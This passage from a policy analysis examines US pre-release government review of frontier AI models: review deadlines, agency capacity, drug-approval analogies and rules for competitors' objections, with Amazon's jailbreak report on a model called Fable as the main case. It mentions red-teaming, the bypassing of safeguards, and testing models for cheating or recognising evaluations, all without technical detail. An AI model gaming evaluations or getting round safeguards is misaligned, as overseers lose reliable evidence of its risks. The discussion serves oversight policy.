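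The 90 days were meant to allow more thorough testing. A former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that companies had done a lot of "hand holding" in earlier evaluations, and that the government now felt ready to test a model on its own (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). An even earlier draft would have made the scheme mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

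Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared it with the draft and found only two notable differences in the section on frontier models: the shorter window and a formal role for the Commerce Secretary. BGR also cited reports that David Sacks had raised concerns about the draft before Trump rejected it. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but had failed overall, because the rest of the text hardly changed.

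According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the cut "a game changer" that would let laboratories comply without delaying their releases. He added that officials meant the order for models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for every new version. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* regards the scheme as mandatory in practice but also welcomes the shorter window, arguing that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. This is consistent with the Epoch index, where the median lead at the top is about seven weeks, almost six weeks shorter than a 90-day review.

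Whether the 30 days delay a release depends on which version of the model the developer hands over. A company could share an early version while it finishes the product and lose no time. But officials later asked for versions as close as possible to the public one. A company that has such a version 30 days before its partner release could often have released it sooner.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. Gold and Holmes say the 90 days ended at the public launch, while BGR treats both limits as ending when trusted partners get the model. If Gold and Holmes are right, the draft limited the whole wait before public launch to 90 days, and the final order limits only the wait before trusted partners get the model. The full 30 days plus a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's 13 days would make the whole wait 43 days.

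None of these accounts connects 30 days to how long the tests take. The figure is between what the draft allowed and what some companies wanted, and probably resulted more from bargaining than from testing.

### A deadline that the agency may miss

The same day, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would give CAISI a deadline. It announced the plan in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan is easy to misattribute to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, which published a copy under the same main title on 18 June with comments by Fatima Faisal Khan between the paragraphs.

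Under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal status, money and staff. Once the agency was capable enough, developers would have to let it evaluate the most advanced models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI didn't finish within a period set by law, whether because it lacked staff or hardware or for any other reason, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI doesn't propose a number of days.

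Khan's main objection in the Institute for Security and Technology analysis is that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An overloaded agency misses more deadlines, so more models go out without a completed evaluation just when many are arriving. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. She also acknowledges that OpenAI's design prevents any single government censor from standing between a company and its users.

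OpenAI has a fair reason for making release the default, because a slow agency should not be able to stop a launch by doing nothing. The Supreme Court's rulings on censorship also require promptness. The plan makes the evaluation compulsory only after CAISI has enough capacity, which answers part of Khan's objection. But an agency with enough staff one year may lose them the next. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Automatic release also gives developers less reason to support the agency's budget, although OpenAI has publicly asked for a larger one.

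A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current allocation. Khan expects much of this to go to experts and secure computers, because running tests takes far less computing power than training a model. She thinks government staff might be able to start sooner than a new industry of certified private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

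Her limited extension works if the overload is temporary. If CAISI always has more work than it can do, each extension delays the next review, and the agency eventually misses the extended deadlines too. The American AI Security Act has the same weakness, since it would allow one 30-day extension and then let the developer deploy.

### Twenty launches and two teams

To illustrate how much capacity a 30-day limit needs, suppose developers submit 20 covered releases a year and each occupies one team for 30 days. The reviews would take 600 team-days. Two teams have 730 days a year between them, so they would be busy 82% of the time, or 89% if each team takes four weeks off.

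Two teams could still fall behind because launches are not evenly spaced. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on the 1st and Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. If all four had needed a review and their developers had applied 30 days ahead, both teams would have been busy when the Opus 5.5 application arrived. They would have started on Opus nine days late and on Gemini three days late.

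If launches come at random, queueing theory gives the average wait for a free team. For two teams and reviews of a fixed length S, it is approximately

½ × S × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the share of time that the teams are busy. With S at 30 days and ρ at 0.82, the average wait is about 31 days, so a typical review would take two months from start to finish. A third team would cut the average wait to under four days.

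The queue's effect on the public depends on what happens by default when the time limit expires. If models stay on hold, 20 developers each wait about 27 extra days, which costs more than $5 billion a year at the earlier example's $10 million a day. A third team of ten specialists would cost a few million. If models are released on expiry and the clock starts at submission, the developers lose nothing, but some models reach the deadline before a team has started reviewing them. The queue would then be shorter than the formula suggests, because models would leave it untested.

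Submissions may cluster more than they would by chance, because developers respond to each other's launches. A reviewer could reduce clustering by letting developers book a slot months ahead, since they know roughly when a training run will end. Booking would also expose a developer that submits three models at once in the hope that the reviewer runs out of time on two of them.

### What deadlines did to drug approval

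The best evidence on how deadlines affect a reviewer comes from the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on applications by set dates.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined drug approvals since 1950 and found that, once the deadlines were in place, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are wide because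 few drugs have such problems.

FDA staff disputed the study in the same journal, saying that its data contained errors and that the link was not statistically significant once they corrected them. In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors used a richer dataset and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established, but the size of the safety effect remains uncertain.

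Even a solid link between approvals made near the deadline and later problems would not prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may decide the easy applications early and leave the difficult ones until the deadline, in which case the later approvals would have had more problems even without the rush.

In a 2005 working paper, Tomas Philipson and co-authors estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they counted the life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, about 56,000. On these figures, faster access saved at least two and a half times as many life-years as it lost.

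Some of these findings apply to AI better than others, and no comparable study of AI models exists. Clearances bunch up just before a deadline because of how officials work, so the same would probably happen in any AI review with a firm deadline. A reviewer could plan for this by monitoring models cleared on the last day more closely after launch.

The comparison with drugs is less apt for the harm from a rushed approval. A drug's side effects often emerge slowly, and patients keep taking it in the meantime. A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster, and Anthropic cut off Fable's users within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Fast withdrawal reduces the harm from a mistaken clearance if the damage is gradual and visible. It helps little if an attacker needs the model for only one afternoon, and not at all if the developer has published the weights.

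Philipson's estimate of the gains is also a weak guide for AI review. A patient whose disease has no other treatment can lose years of life waiting for a drug, while most people waiting for a new model can use an existing one. The estimate is more relevant to review capacity, because the law that sped up drug reviews paid for extra reviewers as well as setting deadlines.

### Thirty days, day by day

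The calendar below is illustrative. It assumes that the testers bring finished tests and that a team is free on the first day.

| Days | Testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Check the package, the accounts and the tools | Fixes any problems with access |
| 3–9 | Run cyber ranges and biology benchmarks with the safeguards off; start automated attacks on the finished product | Answers technical questions |
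| 10–16 | Attack the safeguards by hand; run prepared scenarios for unsupervised behaviour | Supplies records of the model's internal use |
| 17–20 | Read the results, look for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the tests, repeat surprising runs | Checks disputed results |
| 21 | Send the findings | Receives the findings |
| 22–26 | Attack the repaired version | Repairs the safeguards or contests the findings |
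| 27–29 | Write the decision and its reasons | Marks trade secrets for removal |
| 30 | Decide | Launches, changes its plans or appeals |

Existing capability tests fit comfortably within the time limit, since each run takes hours or days and testers can do many runs at once. The limit also leaves time for prepared behaviour tests and a serious attempt to break the safeguards.

Building a new range and running an uplift trial both take too long, so testers have to do that work between launches, on earlier models.

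Repairs have the least slack in this calendar. It allows five days for them, while Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable ready within 18 days of the suspension. A flaw of that kind reported on day 21 might not be fixed until day 39, and the testers would still have to check the repair. A 30-day review can find such a flaw but will often end before the developer has fixed it. The rule should let a developer that accepts a finding pause the time limit while it fixes the flaw.

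The 14-day limit that some companies wanted would expire before testers had finished attacking the safeguards. Ninety days would allow time to fix problems and run a second round of tests, and perhaps a laboratory trial if volunteers had already been recruited.

### Three ways to divide the time

A fixed limit gives every covered model the same review period. It is the easiest to plan around and the hardest to abuse, because officials have no discretion over its length. But under a one-month limit, a model that looks harmless after a week still waits the full month, and a worrying one gets no extra time.

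Merger officials use a short first phase and a longer second one for the cases that need it. Suppose an AI reviewer spent ten days on every model and another 30 on the quarter it flagged. With 20 releases a year, 15 developers would wait ten days and five would wait 40. The average wait would be 17.5 days, compared with 30 if every model got a 30-day review. The work would fall from 600 team-days to 350, and two teams would be busy only 48% of the time.

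The savings depend on the first phase catching the dangerous models. In the calendar above, ten days covers the capability tests but only the start of the safeguards work. The first phase would therefore be good at recognising models that can't do much harm but bad at clearing those whose safety depends on their filters. Models with Mythos-level skills should probably go straight to the second phase. To protect themselves, officials may also send too many models to the second phase, so the law should require them to give reasons each time and to get a court's permission for any longer review.

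Under staged release, some users get the model while the review continues. The encryption rules let companies sell immediately to approved countries while a review continues, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. A slow review does less harm under this approach because early users already benefit, and their use can reveal problems that testers miss.

The drawback is that the large customers who most want a quick decision may already have access as partners, which gives them little reason to complain about a delay for everyone else. Around 100 organisations had access under the American arrangements by August, and De Mooy points out that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A partner stage therefore needs its own deadline and public rules for joining, or it can turn into a permanent restriction. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the current arrangement,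 accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model, but only temporarily and with access to the courts.

The two approaches can be combined for a hosted model. A developer could hand over the model, receive a first decision after ten days, and give partners access during any second phase. The government would have to clear the model for public release or go to court by a fixed date. Open weights can't follow that schedule, because a single partner could leak the file and make the model public. For an open model with dangerous skills, the whole review has to be finished before any copy leaves the company, and a missed deadline should lead to a hearing rather than automatic release.

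## Handling objections from competitors

A reviewer with a few weeks and a small staff needs help finding flaws, and the developer's competitors are among the few organisations that can give it. They employ people who build and attack the same kind of model, they can afford large tests, and some of them resell the product they compete with. But they also gain if the release is delayed, whether the flaw they report is real or exaggerated, so the reviewer needs rules that encourage useful reports and deter exaggerated ones.

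### What an objection is worth

For a company that cares only about money, an objection to a rival's launch pays if

p × d × g > k + s × F

where

- p is the chance that the objection causes a delay;
- d is the length of the delay in days;
- g is what the company gains from each day of delay;
- k is the cost of preparing the objection;
- s is the chance that the reviewer proves the objection was abusive; and
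- F is the penalty for abuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that an objection has a 5% chance of causing a 30-day delay, and each day of delay is worth $1 million to the rival. The objection is then worth $1.5 million on average. If it costs $50,000 to prepare and carries no penalty, it returns 30 times its cost. It would still be profitable if the chance of a delay were only one in 500.

A delay costs the public more than it benefits the rival. At the $10 million a day assumed earlier, a 5% chance of a 30-day delay costs the public $15 million on average. The risk of delay grows with the number of objectors. If five companies each file an objection, and each objection independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one delay is about 23%.

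A reviewer can make baseless objections unprofitable by making delay depend on evidence. If a baseless objection has only a 0.1% chance of causing a delay, its expected value is $30,000, which is less than it costs. Penalties can also remove the profit, but if the reviewer can prove abuse in only one case out of ten, the penalty in this example has to exceed $14.5 million. A penalty that large might also deter a company from reporting an honest but uncertain finding.

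The formula leaves out retaliation. Large AI developers launch several models a year, so a company that objects to a competitor's model may soon face an objection to one of its own. Fear of retaliation could discourage frivolous objections, but it could also keep developers quiet about real flaws in each other's models. This fear wouldn't affect a company whose own models never come under review.

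### Amazon's report on Fable 5

The best-documented objection to a frontier model is Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, which set off the June suspension. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the report reached the government. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled earlier to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories.

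This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. But an unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials asked for Amazon's views before or during the call, but it is unclear whether anyone asked Amazon to run the tests. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that Amazon did not confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to officials. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

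Amazon had financial reasons to want Fable to succeed. By June it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company, a stake worth about $159 billion at the offering price, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Stock Falls as AI Sell-Off Hits Anthropic's Biggest Backer*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years from May 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips.

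Amazon also had reasons to welcome a delay. It develops its own language models, called Nova, and in February it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, according to El Cronista's *Llegó tarde a la IA y ahora apuesta miles de millones*. It also had a security interest, because criminals could use a better hacking tool against its cloud customers.

Nobody has established Amazon's motive. Sabotage seems unlikely, because Amazon's stake in Anthropic and its sales of computing power were probably worth more than anything Nova could have gained from a few weeks without Fable. But that is an inference from the sums involved, and Jassy may not have expected his warning to lead to export controls. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon’s Andy Jassy Plans To Stay Invested In Anthropic* reports that he told CNBC in November that Amazon planned to hold its Anthropic shares for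 a long time. He said this five months after his warning, in the week of the listing, so it adds little evidence about the motive.

No public account names the five or more other companies that called officials, so nobody outside government can check whether they compete with Anthropic or had tested Fable themselves.

It is also unclear how much difference the warnings made. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, before Fable's launch, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. Amazon's finding may have given officials an occasion for controls they already wanted.

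Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, told Axios that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". In June a government official made the decision and Amazon only supplied evidence, so the two roles were formally separate. That gives little protection if the official acts on a competitor's evidence before an independent party has checked it.

### Petitions against generic drugs

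A single case can't show how often competitors would abuse a right to object. Other industries have longer records, but applying them to AI relies on analogy.

The closest parallel is the citizen petition, which the FDA created in the 1970s so that ordinary people could raise concerns about food and drugs. Makers of brand-name drugs use it to challenge generics, the cheaper copies that competitors sell once patents run out. According to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017), delaying a generic by even a few months can bring the brand-name maker hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue.

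Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, studied these petitions twice. He and Daryl Wander reviewed petitions filed between 2001 and 2010. Brand-name companies filed 68% of them, and 78% of those targeted generics, according to FDAnews' *FDAAA's Citizen Petition Reforms Failing to Stem Generic-Halting Hijinks*. The FDA granted 19% of the petitions and denied 81%.

Congress had tried to fix the problem in the middle of that period, in 2007, by adding section 505(q) to the drug law. Under that section, the FDA may not delay approval of a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must answer the petition within 150 days, down from the original 180. It can dismiss a petition at once if the petition's main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory question on its face.

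The companies kept filing petitions. Carrier and Wander considered the provision unsuccessful, according to *New Study Examines Citizen Petitions; Concludes that Petitions are on the Rise* (Karst, 2012). *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) later examined the petitions that section 505(q) covers. Brand-name companies filed 92% of these petitions from 2011 to 2015, and the FDA denied more than 90%, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016).

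The timing and targets of the brand-name companies' petitions are better grounds for suspecting bad faith than the denials are. People outside the drug and device industries also get a favourable result only about 13% of the time, and their petitions often fail because they offer too little evidence. The two Carrier studies cover different sets of petitions, so the higher denial rate in the later one doesn't show that petitions got worse.

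The law may have worked even though companies still file petitions. Congress limited a petition's power to delay approval, and the FDA has attributed only a small number of late approvals to petitions in its reports to Congress. Carrier still considers petitions a hidden cause of delay, partly because the agency often answers a petition at about the same time as it approves the generic. Even if the official count is right, companies have reason to keep filing. A delay worth $200 million justifies a $50,000 petition if the chance of success is above one in 4,000. A limit on delay can therefore protect the public even if the agency still has to answer many weak petitions.

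### Movers in Kentucky

Kentucky gave competitors much more power. Until 2014, a new moving company needed a certificate from the state, and existing movers could protest its application. A single protest forced the state to hold a hearing, which could take up to a year, and the applicant usually had to hire a lawyer.

A federal court struck the procedure down for movers in *Bruner v. Zawacki* (Reeves, 2014). According to the ruling, new companies filed 39 applications after 2007. Existing movers filed 114 protests, and members of the public filed none. Of the applications that had been decided, 19 had drawn a protest. Sixteen of those applicants gave up, and the state turned down the other three after hearings. The state had never given a certificate to a new company over a competitor's protest.

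The protesters never offered evidence about an applicant's safety record. One testified that the applicant "would be a great mover" but that Louisville did not need another. In another case, two protesting companies offered to sell the applicant a certificate for $25,000.

The law encouraged this by requiring applicants to show that existing moving services were inadequate, so a competitor could win by proving that customers already had enough movers. Judge Danny Reeves left the test of competence in place but found that the protests served no legitimate purpose, because protecting companies from competition is not one. Sandefur (2014), in *PLF opens the road for free enterprise in Kentucky!*, adds that about half the states had similar certificate laws. Sandefur's organisation represented the new mover and campaigns against such laws, but the state did not dispute that applicants commonly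 gave up after a protest.

A reviewer of AI models should consider a competitor's claim that a model can attack hospitals. It should refuse to consider objections that the market already has enough models or that a launch would hurt a competitor's sales.

### Satellite rivals at the FCC

Objections from competitors have worked better at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites. A competitor can file a petition to deny a licence. By law, the petition must give specific facts showing that granting the licence would be against the public interest, supported by a sworn statement from someone who knows those facts first-hand. The applicant can reply. If the petition raises no substantial question of fact, the commission can reject it without a hearing.

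In April 2020 SpaceX asked the commission for permission to move about 2,800 planned Starlink satellites to lower orbits. Several competitors objected, including Amazon, which was planning its own network, and the satellite company Viasat. They argued that the change would increase interference and the risk of collisions. SpaceX accused Amazon of trying to hold back a working service to protect one that was years away. The commission approved the change in April 2021 but required SpaceX to stay below 580 kilometres and to accept some extra interference. Amazon said these conditions addressed its main concerns.

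The objectors had a commercial interest, but they also raised problems serious enough for the commission to act on. Approval took a year, though the objections were probably not the only cause of the delay. Viasat then went to court to demand an environmental review. The court refused to suspend the approval while it considered the case, so SpaceX kept launching. Viasat lost in 2022, when the court held that harm to its business was not the kind of harm that environmental law exists to prevent.

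This dispute shows that a reviewer can turn a competitor's technical point into a condition and still let the product go ahead, though one case isn't enough to tell how satellite petitions usually turn out.

### Why antitrust law is a weak deterrent

A developer that loses weeks of sales to a false report might want to sue the competitor that made it. In the United States, an antitrust suit would face the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields people from antitrust liability for asking the government to act, even if they want the government to harm a competitor. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In *Noerr*, railroads had campaigned publicly for laws that would hurt truckers, and the court held that antitrust law didn't forbid the campaign. The doctrine rests largely on the First Amendment right to petition the government.

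A sham petition loses this protection. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), established truckers had allegedly opposed competitors' licence applications regardless of merit. The Supreme Court let the suit against them proceed and noted that lies tolerated in politics may be unprotected before a court or agency. In 1993 it held that a lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless (no reasonable person could expect to win) and the company is using the process itself, rather than the result, to hurt a competitor. Several appeals courts apply a looser test to a long series of filings.

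The Federal Trade Commission tried to use this exception against ViroPharma, a drug company that had made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three court cases while trying to keep generic versions of its antibiotic off the market. The courts dismissed the commission's suit because the conduct had ended years earlier, so they never decided whether the campaign was a sham.

A report like Amazon's would almost certainly be immune, because its researchers had a real finding and Anthropic itself reproduced the results. A company can exaggerate how much a real finding matters without making its report baseless. Lawmakers who want to discourage exaggeration have to do it through the reviewer's rules for filing objections.

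### Rules that incumbents write or read first

A company can also slow its competitors without objecting, by helping to write the rules or reading them first. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects lobbying for favourable rules too.

Large developers are already writing some of the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the August framework. Business Standard reports that the companies that signed the September accord will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so companies that may one day report each other's flaws are deciding how serious a flaw has to be to warrant a report. These companies also know the most about jailbreaks, so a scale written without them would probably be worse. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the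 draft, inviting outside comments and adopting the final version itself.

Secret rules can favour the companies that have seen them. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that the government may have to withhold some parts, but want it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that a framework that only the largest companies have seen "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture", and entrench the largest laboratories' models.

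Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations about the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, agrees with the coalition that secrecy favours the companies that have read the rules. This is still a prediction, because the coalition's letter doesn't identify a developer that has lost business because of the secrecy.

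A good argument on the other side is that pre-release review of the most capable models burdens the largest companies first. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework would mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Since open models are exempt, the briefing missed by companies outside the meetings was arguably about duties they don't have.

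That is probably right about small developers today, but it is less convincing for a developer whose next model might be covered. OpenAI can plan its launch around the review and prepare what the testers need. A newcomer might learn only after training its model that the review covers it, and then lose weeks getting ready. Publishing the rules would help the newcomer without making the review less strict for leading developers.

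A company just below the review threshold benefits when a leading developer's release is delayed, and because it is exempt from review, it doesn't have to fear an objection in return. Reviewers should expect many of the weaker objections to come from such companies.

### Seven safeguards

A designer can borrow most of the protection it needs from these other fields.

An objector should first supply reproducible evidence: the exact version of the model, the inputs, settings and outputs, and the number of attempts, including those that failed. It should also say what harm the reported flaw makes possible and whether existing models can do the same thing. The FDA already makes drug companies certify that their petitions include unfavourable information they know about. In AI reviews, the objector should send its evidence privately to the reviewer and the developer, because a published jailbreak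 helps attackers.

This requirement also saves the reviewer time. If each of the 20 yearly releases in the earlier example drew five objections, and each objection took a team two days to check, the work would take 200 team-days, more than a quarter of the time two teams have. A reviewer that could reject untested claims after reading them would keep most of that time for real findings.

Next, the objector should disclose its interests: competing products, shares in the developer, contracts with it, and whether anyone requested or paid for the test. It should also say when it found the flaw. That date would expose a company that discovered a problem as a trusted partner and withheld it until launch day. The FDA's form includes both the date and any payments. An interest shouldn't disqualify a finding, since nearly everyone able to test a frontier model has one, but the reviewer should consider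 it when deciding how carefully to check. Employees who report their own company should be able to do so confidentially.

The reviewer's own staff, or a laboratory that neither company chose, should then replicate the finding. In June Anthropic chose Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), she thought no repair could meaningfully remove the technique. She was one of about 100 security professionals who signed an open letter against the export controls. Kahn cites an Axios source who said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her may have made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak works, but the episode shows that an expert chosen by one side may do little to settle a dispute.

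An objection should not automatically stop a launch. Congress applied this principle to generic drugs in 2007, with an exception for public health, and a review of AI models needs a similar exception. At the earlier rate, a three-day hold costs the public $30 million. If a dangerous model would do $33 billion of harm, the rule for holding a model justifies this hold whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%, so almost any credible report would qualify. But a three-day hold is worth $3 million to the rival in the example, so a $50,000 objection would be profitable if it had a 2% chance of causing one. An emergency hold should therefore require evidence from tests that the reviewer can rerun, and it should end after a few days unless replication supports the claim.

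Objectors also need a short deadline. In the Starlink case, the FCC's rules gave competitors 30 days to file a petition, the applicant ten days to respond and the objectors five more to reply. The petition period alone would use up a one-month review. A reviewer of AI models could give trusted partners ten days to object after they get access, and require companies that find a flaw after launch to report it within three days. A company that misses its deadline should lose its right to a formal answer, but the reviewer should still consider late evidence of severe danger.

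The developer should get notice, see the full evidence and have a chance to reply. Even in an emergency, it should have a day or two to answer before officials turn a short hold into a long one. Officials should also keep a record of private calls about a model under review. In many of its proceedings, the FCC requires companies to file summaries of their private meetings with officials so that opponents can respond.

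Penalties for bad faith are the hardest to get right. They should apply to companies that invent results, hide failed attempts or conceal an interest, but never to companies that make honest mistakes. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors have to prove intent. The reviewer could add a fine and, for repeat offenders, refuse to consider further objections unless someone independent has already replicated the findings behind them.

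### The Fable report under these rules

| Safeguard | What happened in June | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible evidence | Amazon documented the technique, and Anthropic reproduced the results on other models | Met for the tasks in the report, but not for tasks that only Mythos can do |
| Disclosure of interests | Amazon's investment was public knowledge, but there is no known formal declaration; the other companies are unnamed | Partly met by Amazon, not by the others |
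| Independent replication | No known independent test before the order; CAISI tested the safeguards later | Not met in time |
| No automatic stay | No rule required a hold, but officials demanded withdrawal within about a day | Not met in practice |
| Short deadline | Amazon reported the flaw two days after launch | Met |
| Notice and reply | Amazon told Anthropic; by Anthropic's account, officials then gave it 90 minutes and no details | Met by Amazon; disputed for the government |
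| Penalties for bad faith | No public evidence of bad faith | No penalty due |

Amazon's report would have done fairly well under these rules. It would have needed a statement of interests and a test of the bypass on harder tasks, though Amazon could probably have supplied both. The government was responsible for most of the failures. The other companies' calls would have been given little weight unless the callers had identified themselves and sent evidence.

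The rules would not necessarily have kept Fable available. A reviewer that took Amazon's finding seriously could have imposed a three-day hold on 12 June and asked CAISI to run that missing test. If the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, Fable would have returned on 15 June instead of 1 July. If it had enabled the harder attacks, officials would have had much better grounds for the suspension than any they have made public.
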